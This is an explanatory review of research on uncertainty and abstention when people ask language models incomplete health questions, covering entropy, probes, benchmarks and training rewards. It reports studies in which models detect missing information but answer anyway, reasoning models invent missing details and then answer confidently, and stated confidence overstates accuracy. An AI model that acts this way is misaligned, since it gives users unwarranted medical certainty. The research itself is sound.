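# Measuring uncertainty when people ask language models incomplete medical questions

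## Incomplete health questions and the uncertainty they create

People now ask chatbots questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" A chatbot replies to users with a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more of it. For most healthy adults the answer is yes, at the dose on the packet and for a few days. In late pregnancy the answer is no, unless a doctor says otherwise, because ibuprofen can narrow a blood vessel that the fetus needs until birth and can reduce the fluid around the fetus. People with kidney disease should generally avoid it too, because it reduces blood flow through the kidneys. Ibuprofen also raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take a blood thinner such as warfarin, because it irritates the stomach lining and makes it harder for blood to clot.

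The question mentions none of these things, so it is an *incomplete question*, one that leaves out at least one fact that would change the right answer. It therefore shows *ambiguity*, which means it has more than one right answer, depending on facts or meanings it does not state. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as the opening example in *Mind the Ambiguity*. They worry that a model cannot spot a contraindication, a reason why a particular patient should not have a treatment, if the patient never mentions it. A pharmacist would ask for the missing facts, but chatbots often answer without them. Building a chatbot that asks at the right moments requires a way to measure how much the answer depends on what the user left out.

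### How many people ask, and what they leave out

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. It found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or at least 200 million people, do so every week. According to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health*, by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), OpenAI's weekly figure had passed 300 million by July. Some of those messages presumably concern insurance and appointments, where a missing fact is less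 harmful.

Some of these people do not go on to see a clinician, who could ask the questions the chatbot did not. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the previous 30 days because of AI advice, which projects to about 14 million US adults.

How often the questions lack a needed fact is much less certain. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered two large public collections of chatbot logs down to about 11,000 health conversations with 25,000 user messages. The average message was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is roughly twenty words or fewer, and 55% of the conversations had only one turn. Requests for information outnumbered every other kind of interaction, including giving context, by almost four to one. These figures suggest that many of the questions may be incomplete, but they don't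 show how many, because a short question can be complete, as is "What is a vasectomy?", one of the paper's own examples.

Chatbots' replies offer more direct evidence. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) compares how four chatbots (Claude, Gemini, Llama and GPT-4o) handled questions from patients. The most common fault was failing to take a history, that is, to ask for the background a doctor would want before advising. The four chatbots did not differ significantly in this respect. A reviewer has reason to mark this fault only when the patient left out something worth asking about, so the result also suggests that some of the questions were incomplete.

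Outside medicine, researchers have measured how often questions are incomplete. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, ran a language-model classifier over several widely used sets of test questions and found that between 16% and over 50% of the questions lacked the context needed for a single reading. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work by Min and colleagues that put the figure at 56% for the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. It would be a mistake to apply these rates to health questions. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" is ambiguous because the date depends on the country, but that ambiguity is harmless.

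*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 32 primary care clinics in which 13.6% of US consultations had missing clinical information. People typing alone, without anyone trained to prompt them, probably leave out more. Paruchuri and colleagues note that patients do not always know which details matter, and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes poor results in earlier trials to users' difficulty in supplying context. Some people may also be reluctant to share details. In the Pew survey, 26% of those who use chatbots for health were not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, sharing personal health information with one. Builders should therefore expect incomplete questions often, but they have no reliable estimate of how often, so they would do well to count them in their own system's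 traffic.

### Missing facts, vague words and contradictions

Liu and colleagues created pairs of clear and ambiguous questions for their experiments by having a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions. The model could remove essential clinical details, replace a specific description with a broader one, or introduce a mild contradiction. All of these changes make a question ambiguous, but the appropriate reply depends on the type of change.

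The ibuprofen question has at least one *missing fact*. It is hard to know which fact to ask for, because nothing in the text points to it. Kirchhof and colleagues compare this with a table of patient data, where a missing entry leaves a blank in a known column. In a conversation, the list of facts that might matter is endless.

The question also contains a *vague word*. "Pain" could mean a sprained ankle or a burning stomach, and if the burning comes from an ulcer, ibuprofen may make the ulcer worse. The assistant can see the word and ask what the user means by it.

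An example of a *contradiction* is "I'm not on any medication. Is ibuprofen safe with my warfarin?" More background will not help until the user says which statement is true. Contradictions fit the idea of ambiguity a little awkwardly, since no real patient matches the text as written. More than one answer is possible because the reader has to guess which statement is wrong.

Sometimes the user's purpose is unclear as well. A person who types "ibuprofen third trimester" may be pregnant and in pain, or may be revising for a nursing exam. Kirchhof and colleagues treat this uncertainty about the task as separate from other kinds. It arises more often with chatbots than it did with older medical software because people use the same chatbot for many different tasks.

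### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the answer that even a perfect model would have, given only the question as written. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in the model's knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a patient in intensive care who has chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue, but whose notes contain no definitive result from coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The patient may have had a heart attack, or may have Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle that has similar symptoms but needs different treatment. Even the best cardiologist could not tell which from those notes. Epistemic uncertainty would arise if a patient gave every relevant detail and asked whether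 ibuprofen is safe with a drug released after the model's training data ended. That question is complete and has one right answer, but the model hasn't learned it.

Liu and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the answer distribution given the question. If x is the question and y a possible answer, then

U(x) = H(p(y | x)) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. One way to picture p(y | x) is to imagine everyone who would type exactly these words, and to work out what share of them should get each answer. Entropy measures how widely those shares spread. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. If one answer is right for everybody, the entropy is 0. Two answers that are each right for half the people give 1 bit, and four equally common answers give 2.

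Entropy does not account for harm. If "yes" is right for 99 people in 100 and "no" for the other one, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, even if the wrong answer would put that one person in hospital. Entropy is also calculated from the true distribution of right answers, which nobody observes. A model's probabilities are an estimate of that distribution, and they also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

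Liu and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible even for a perfectly trained model", but this is true only of the question as written, and asking the patient one more question might remove the uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the part that more information will not reduce. By adding information he means enlarging the training set, choosing a better model or otherwise improving its predictive power. None of these will reveal whether the person asking is pregnant. The patient's reply changes the input to a longer text x′, which has its own entropy. That entropy is usually lower, but a mention of mild kidney trouble, for example, can turn a fairly safe yes into an open question.

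A model can also get missing facts without asking the user. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets US users connect medical records and Apple Health data, which could supply some of what a message omits. But records and questions will still leave some gaps, because patients cannot report a condition, such as kidney disease, that nobody has diagnosed.

### The dispute over the distinction

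Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits conversational systems badly, largely because these systems can ask questions. At any point in a conversation, the text so far fixes what anyone could infer, so one can call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric and say that a follow-up question only moves the system on to a different text. But because the system can ask that question, the uncertainty is reducible, and one can equally call it epistemic. They draw on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's 2009 argument about engineering models, which treats uncertainty as epistemic until the agent decides to stop gathering information. It then becomes aleatoric, and turns epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question. On this view, the kind of uncertainty depends only on what the agent intends to do about it.

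They also find that specialists disagree about the terms even in very simple cases. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two, that the answer is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities say it is at its maximum. Others define it by how many possibilities remain, and they say it is close to zero because only two are left.

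Then there is the problem of measurement. A standard formula splits the total uncertainty as follows:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x).

Here θ stands for one of several models that all fit the training data. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions, and it serves as the aleatoric part. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree, and serves as the epistemic part. The uncertainty is all aleatoric if every model gives yes and no equal probability, and all epistemic if half the models give yes a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0. However, Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean that they put every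 input in the same order). One of those experiments used an ensemble of image classifiers, and photographs do not leave out facts in the way that patients do, so these correlations may not hold for medical questions.

Kirchhof and colleagues accept that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful during training and as shorthand for an author's intention, provided the author defines the terms and says what the estimate is for.

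For a medical assistant, their objection to the names seems stronger than any objection to the distinction itself. The patient with chest pain needs a test result, which a better model would not supply, while the patient asking about the new drug has already said everything relevant, so further questions would waste their time. A system that cannot tell these situations apart will mishandle one of them. If aleatoric uncertainty is always relative to a fixed text, the term keeps a stable meaning, and its value changes with the text, as it should. The measurement problem is harder to dismiss, because a score described as aleatoric may respond just as strongly to the model's lack of knowledge. Testing the score on complete but difficult questions would show whether it does.

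### Activations, probes and two ways to grade a score

One way to get such a score is to look inside the model. A language model represents each token of a question as a long list of numbers, which it updates at every layer, or stage, of its computation. These numbers are called *hidden activations*, and the user doesn't see them. Liu and colleagues use the activations at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole prompt but before it generates any text.

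A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of the input, in this case whether the question is ambiguous. It learns from labelled examples and doesn't change the model. Liu and colleagues use a very simple probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the labels well, the activations contain information that correlates with them. That information might be about ambiguity or about another difference between the two sets of questions, such as length.

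*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups, based only on the order of the scores. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the questions it scores 0.7 are ambiguous. A probe can do well on either AUROC or calibration and badly on the other. One that gives 0.51 to every ambiguous question and 0.49 to every clear one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. If 30% of questions are ambiguous, a probe that gives 0.3 to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate ambiguous questions from clear ones.

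## Why models answer instead of asking

A chatbot that answers the ibuprofen question with a plain yes may have failed to detect that pregnancy, kidney disease or a blood thinner would change the answer, or it may have detected this and said yes anyway. A model can be said to detect a gap if it names the gap when asked about it or mentions it in its written reasoning. If nothing in the model reflects the missing fact, a probe can't detect it, and the builder has to supply the knowledge another way, such as with a checklist in the prompt. If the model does detect the gap, the builder can use that signal to make the system ask.

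### Failing to notice, and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested recognition and behaviour on the same questions. They drew 1,000 trivia questions from AmbigQA, a set of Google queries that annotators have sorted into ambiguous and clear, and gave them to ten models, mostly from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 generations. In one run the models simply answered. In another they had to say whether each question was ambiguous. Six of the ten show the pattern:

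| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Asked for clarification (ambiguous) | Asked for clarification (clear) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
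| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Most of the models labelled well over half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it.

The table supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its labels barely distinguish the two. Even the two best models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applied the label to ambiguous questions only about 24 percentage points more often than to clear ones. The prompt also defined ambiguity at length and told the models to list the possible interpretations, which probably encouraged them to find some. Still, GPT-4.1's labels contain some information about ambiguity that is almost entirely absent from its ordinary replies.

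Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. Many medical assistants retrieve documents before they answer, and a confidently written page about ibuprofen may also make them less likely to ask.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer, offer another way to separate failing to notice missing information from noticing it but answering anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the steps mentioned the missing information. After initial training on problems with missing premises, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model mentioned the gap in its reasoning on 77.8% of incomplete problems but abstained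 on only 63.6%. If it abstained only when its reasoning mentioned the gap, it failed to mention the gap in about 22 problems out of 100, and mentioned it but still answered in about 14. The same calculation for a smaller DeepSeek model gives about 35 and 12. Gu and colleagues concentrate on the failure to act, but by this calculation the failure to notice was more common.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that when reasoning models noticed missing information, they tended to do so within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and then kept reasoning. The prompt had warned them that information might be missing, so the figure probably overstates how early they would notice without a warning.

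A model can't detect an ambiguity if it lacks the knowledge behind it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has learned about only one of the films has nothing to clarify. They found that larger models could produce more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions, though even the best fell well short of the full set. Similarly, a model that has never learned that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels has no reason to ask about lithium when someone asks about ibuprofen. The model's missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) hides the ambiguity in the question (aleatoric uncertainty), so an uncertainty score based on the model's own answers or activations will be low when it should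 be high.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a wider range of questions than trivia. It assembled 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and ran 20 models on them. It sorts the reasons for abstaining into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

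A reply counts as abstention if it avoids a direct answer in almost any way, including by asking a question, adding a caveat or answering only part of what the user wanted. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical diagnosis questions with missing patient information. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. On some datasets, the more accurate models abstained less.

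To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. It often expressed doubt or invented the missing detail in its reasoning, then gave a definite final answer.

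Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same pattern in six pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions did better on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, and the reasoning versions did worse.

These comparisons don't show that reasoning always has this effect. The reasoning models in both are small or mid-sized open ones, and Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they changed the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark that scores whole conversations on general questions and penalizes unnecessary turns. On it, GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, did better than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shows that a model can clarify well without a reasoning mode, but not that having one is harmful.

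### Proposed causes

One explanation is that the model answers as if the patient were typical. Most writing about ibuprofen addresses generally healthy adults, so a model trained to produce likely text will probably give advice that suits them. Tsvilodub and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where models replaced a missing number with a "common" value, such as the usual number of students on a campus, and used it in the calculation.

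*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models on 171 questions about patients following a prescribed procedure. The prompt told the models not to infer anything about the patient's state that they could not observe. Each model still made at least one error on an average of 36.3% to 59.1% of the questions, depending on the model. More context settled some points about the procedure but also led to new unsupported inferences. These error rates include other faults, such as moving on before the patient had finished the current step, so they don't show how often the models made unsupported assumptions about the patient.

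Saying that a model fills in missing details also describes a bad answer more than it explains one. A model that assumes the patient is a healthy adult could still state that assumption or ask about it. The other proposed causes concern what training rewards.

Training on exam questions may be one reason models answer instead of asking. A medical exam question gives the patient's age, history and test results so that exactly one option is right, which means a model trained on such questions gets few examples where it should ask. The best evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, even though its abstention improved on most other kinds of questions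 that it should not answer directly. They suspect that the examples included few incomplete questions, but they did not test this by adding more.

Testing models with exams can also hide the problem. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that recent models with high exam scores still gave overconfident replies when half of the user's last message in a health conversation had been deleted.

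Ratings may also encourage models to answer instead of asking. Developers commonly train a model on comparisons between two replies to the same message, making replies like the preferred one more likely. A rater who sees only one turn compares a finished answer with a clarifying question without seeing whether the question would lead to a better answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this biases raters towards complete but presumptuous answers.

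Their remedy was to rate a reply by whether it led to the answer the user wanted. For each ambiguous question, they simulated several users, each wanting a different answer. The model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the model then gave that user a final answer. They preferred the clarifying question that led to the right answer for the most users. If a direct answer did equally well, they preferred it, which discouraged needless questions.

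In tests on three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this training raised F1 by about 4 to 6 points compared with training on ratings of single replies. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of wanted answers the system found with the share of its answers that were right. For Llama 3, it rose from 30.9 to 36.5.

This result is weaker evidence for the rating explanation than it looks, because both sets of models in the comparison always asked a question. The experiment shows that ratings of single replies select less useful questions, not that raters prefer answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could choose whether to ask, and its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The Tülu 3 results count a little against ratings as the main cause, because the sharp drop came before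 the model had trained on any preferences.

The argument about scoring is the easiest to make precise. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, then guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is never worse. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 point and "I don't know" earns r. Guessing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining pays only if

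p < (1 + r)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with this scoring on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The trained models behaved much as the formula predicts. Before training, both answered "I don't know" to about 7% of the questions when they had the option. At r = −0.5 the threshold is p = 0.25, the accuracy of blind guessing with four options, so abstaining never scores higher on average than guessing, and both models stopped abstaining altogether. At r = 0.3 the threshold is 0.65, and the larger model abstained on 41% of questions.

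Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems, and it refused 68.1% of unanswerable test questions. A model trained the same way but without the unanswerable problems refused 4.4%. This supports the exam explanation as much as the scoring one, because a model that sees only complete questions in training is never rewarded for abstaining.

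The formula also shows why moderate rewards for abstaining may do little for incomplete health questions. If "yes" is right for 99 people in 100, p is 0.99, and a model trained this way will answer unless "I don't know" earns more than 0.98. If abstaining earns nothing, the model will abstain only when a wrong answer loses more than 99 points. Scoring that treats all errors alike does not account for harm, and neither does entropy, so such scoring favours a confident "yes".

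These explanations are compatible, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for the combination of complete training questions and accuracy scoring, because researchers have changed that training and seen the behaviour change too.

### What training can change

Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to imitate worked examples, some of which ended with "I don't know" and a statement of what was missing. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies to each problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. On answerable problems, a right answer scored 1 and "I don't know" scored −1. On unanswerable problems, "I don't know" scored 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly identified the missing information.

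Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share on which the model also identified the problem rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, but reached 36.2% without the penalty for them.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does relative to the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable problems is arguably a fairer comparison. That version got 67.5% of answerable questions right and refused 0.5% of them, while Abstain-R1 got 57.2% right and refused 20.4%. Learning to abstain may therefore have left accuracy about ten points lower than the same training could otherwise have achieved.

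Prompting was a strong alternative to further training. With five worked examples in its prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused 66.2% of unanswerable questions and 15.0% of answerable ones. A builder who can run a larger model should probably try prompting first. Liang and colleagues exclude questions whose meaning is unclear, so their results cover missing facts but not vague wording.

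Tsvilodub and colleagues reward a model for stopping once it has found the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

A reply counts as correct if it gives the right answer or abstains with good reason. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention improved by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points (the abstract and the results section give different averages), while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. The reasoning became 44% shorter, which makes the system cheaper to run.

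They also tried rewarding only correctness, counting a justified abstention as correct. This also improved abstention but lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Adding a simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from including incomplete questions and giving credit for abstaining on them. The efficiency term mainly saves computation.

Gu and colleagues address cases where a model detects that information is missing but answers anyway. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to state whether a question is answerable before attempting a solution, and to abstain if it is not. After this training, models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they had detected the gap. The method can help less with gaps the model misses, although the required check may help it detect some of them.

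On medical exam questions, the larger model trained by Jha and colleagues, with 4 billion parameters, cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3% by abstaining, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. It lost nearly one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. With the same reward, the 2-billion-parameter model answered "I don't know" to every question. It had been right less than half the time, so if it could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, always abstaining scored best. The test set had only about 100 questions. All of them were complete, so the study concerns gaps in the models' knowledge, not facts missing from the questions.

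Zhou and colleagues did the closest medical work on missing information. They fine-tuned four 70-billion-parameter models on about 17,000 hospital notes, labelled by whether each note met the diagnostic criteria for the disease. Training raised the models' accuracy at recognising insufficient evidence from at most 0.057 to between 0.594 and 0.658. Their accuracy averaged 0.471 on diseases absent from the training notes and 0.497 on notes from another institution, so much of the skill transferred.

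The trained models were much worse at explaining the uncertainty, with accuracy between 0.214 and 0.245. An assistant has to identify a missing fact before it can ask for it, so this weakness would matter a great deal. The notes also averaged more than 1,600 words, while a typical message to a chatbot has about twenty. A model that can check a long note against a list of criteria won't necessarily ask the right question when someone types one line.

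### The strongest current models

Nearly all of these experiments used small or superseded models, and newer ones are better at recognizing ambiguity. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) tested whether models could spot health queries that lacked information about the patient. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 88.2% of them and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 97.3% and wrongly flagged 15.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 77.4% and wrongly flagged 16.3%. GPT-4.1 had called about half of Su and Cardie's clear questions ambiguous. A difference that large probably reflects real progress, though health queries may also be easier to sort than trivia.

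Current models also ask questions when the task explicitly allows it. *PSEBench* (2026) includes 1,362 reports of patient-safety incidents, each with a fact missing, and lets the model request information before it classifies the incident. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models averaged about one question per case, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash often didn't ask. Three models specialised for medicine almost never asked, so medical training alone does not ensure that a model will ask. Llama-3.1-8B usually asked four or more questions but rarely found the missing fact. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a set of 333 clinical tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 90.8% of the questions that a clinician must ask, Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% and GPT-6 Astra covered 88.0%.

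An ordinary chat doesn't invite the model to ask questions. When Afrasyab cut half of the user's last message, AI judges found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered too confidently about a quarter of the time, and the stricter of two independent clinicians considered only 52% of a sample of 50 replies appropriate. The sample is small, but the contrast with tests that do invite questions suggests that when the strongest models fail now, it is more often because nothing in the conversation prompts them to look for missing information than because they can't recognise that it's missing.

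## Measuring ambiguity from the model's answers

Even when a chatbot doesn't ask about missing facts, its answers may show uncertainty. If it answers the ibuprofen question ten times and gives six yeses and four noes, a system can detect the uncertainty from that split, without access to the model's activations. Researchers have built many uncertainty scores on this idea, mostly to predict whether an answer is right, but a score that does this well can still fail to detect that a question is incomplete.

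### Token probability, semantic entropy and stated confidence

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. *Token probability* scores use these numbers directly. In a multiple-choice test, the score can simply be the probability of the letter that the model chose. For a longer answer y to a question x, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives p(y | x), and the uncertainty score is

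U = −log₂ p(y | x).

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.684 and U is −log₂(0.684), or 0.55 bits. Long answers get low probabilities just because they contain more tokens, so a common variant divides U by the number of tokens. These scores take almost no extra computation because the model already computes the token probabilities, but some providers don't reveal those probabilities.

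Token probabilities also mix up wording and meaning. "Yes", "Yes, that's fine" and "You can" compete with each other for probability, although they give the same advice. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning, often by using a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

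SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C),

where p(C) is the share of the answers that fall in group C. (Some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities.) Suppose that a model gives ten differently worded answers to the ibuprofen question, of which seven amount to yes, two refer the user to a pharmacist and one amounts to no. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. The semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten answers amount to yes, it is 0.

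The third kind of score is *stated confidence*, which the system gets by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. It can ask in the original prompt, or feed the finished answer back and ask for a probability. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number in the same way as any other text, and the number may not match how often the model is right.

### How the scores perform on medical questions

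*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these scores, stated confidence and token probability, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several open ones, each chose a letter and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Here AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Across models, it ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7 for stated confidence and from about 0.7 to 0.87 for token probability, which did better for every model. The models' typical stated confidence was at least 90, even though the weakest got only 56.5% of the questions right.

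For GPT-4o, the best cut-off for token probability was so high that it rounded to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66% of the time. An answer with a token probability near 100% can therefore still be in the less reliable group, and a builder who uses token probability has to choose the cut-off from test results.

Exam questions are complete, so these scores only had to detect gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) set a task in which the input often doesn't settle the answer. They turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two open models whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. Both token probability and stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.5, no better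 than guessing. The token-based probabilities barely varied between patients, all falling between 0.323 and 0.337. Llama 3 70B's stated probabilities of heart failure were off by 0.77 on average in the basic version of the test. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, so most of those probabilities must have been far too high.

A conventional classifier did better on all three diagnoses, but it had learned from other patients in the same group, while the language models saw no examples. Both language models are also old now, and long lists of laboratory values are hard for a language model to read. Still, the study is a useful warning against treating the probability of the word "yes" as the probability of a disease.

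Researchers have done less work on repeated sampling when medical information is missing. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions in which a habitual medical response leads to the wrong answer, and 53 of these included an option to seek more data. In one question, the patient appears unconscious and the right first step is to try to wake them, but GPT-4o did not choose it. Each model answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days between runs, and the researchers measured how consistent its answers were. This method is much like semantic entropy, but the answers are lettered options, so they don't need to be grouped by meaning.

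The best models got about half the questions right, against an average of 66% for five physicians, and each model's repeated answers agreed with each other more than its accuracy justified. Smaller models were even more overconfident. A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer consistently, and sampling it again then doesn't reveal the error. Kim and colleagues give these calibration results for all 100 questions together, so we can't tell whether missing information caused more overconfidence than the other traps.

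### What answer probabilities cannot reveal

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why such scores work on ordinary trivia and fail when a question has several right answers. Let p* be the true distribution of right answers and p the distribution of the model's answers, both grouped by meaning. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy of the two, which splits into two parts:

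CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the aleatoric uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues also use. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic uncertainty.

If a question has exactly one right answer, H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy in the model's answers then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is 0.90 bits, the likelier answer has a probability of 0.68. The right answer can't have a higher probability than that, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.56 bits.

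Low entropy usually means a small error if the model is good on average. A model that gives 97% to a wrong answer has at most 3% left for the right one, so its loss on that question is at least 5.06 bits. Suppose its average loss over all questions is 0.3 bits and it is this confident on 80% of them. Then at most about 7% of its confident answers can be wrong, or the average would be higher.

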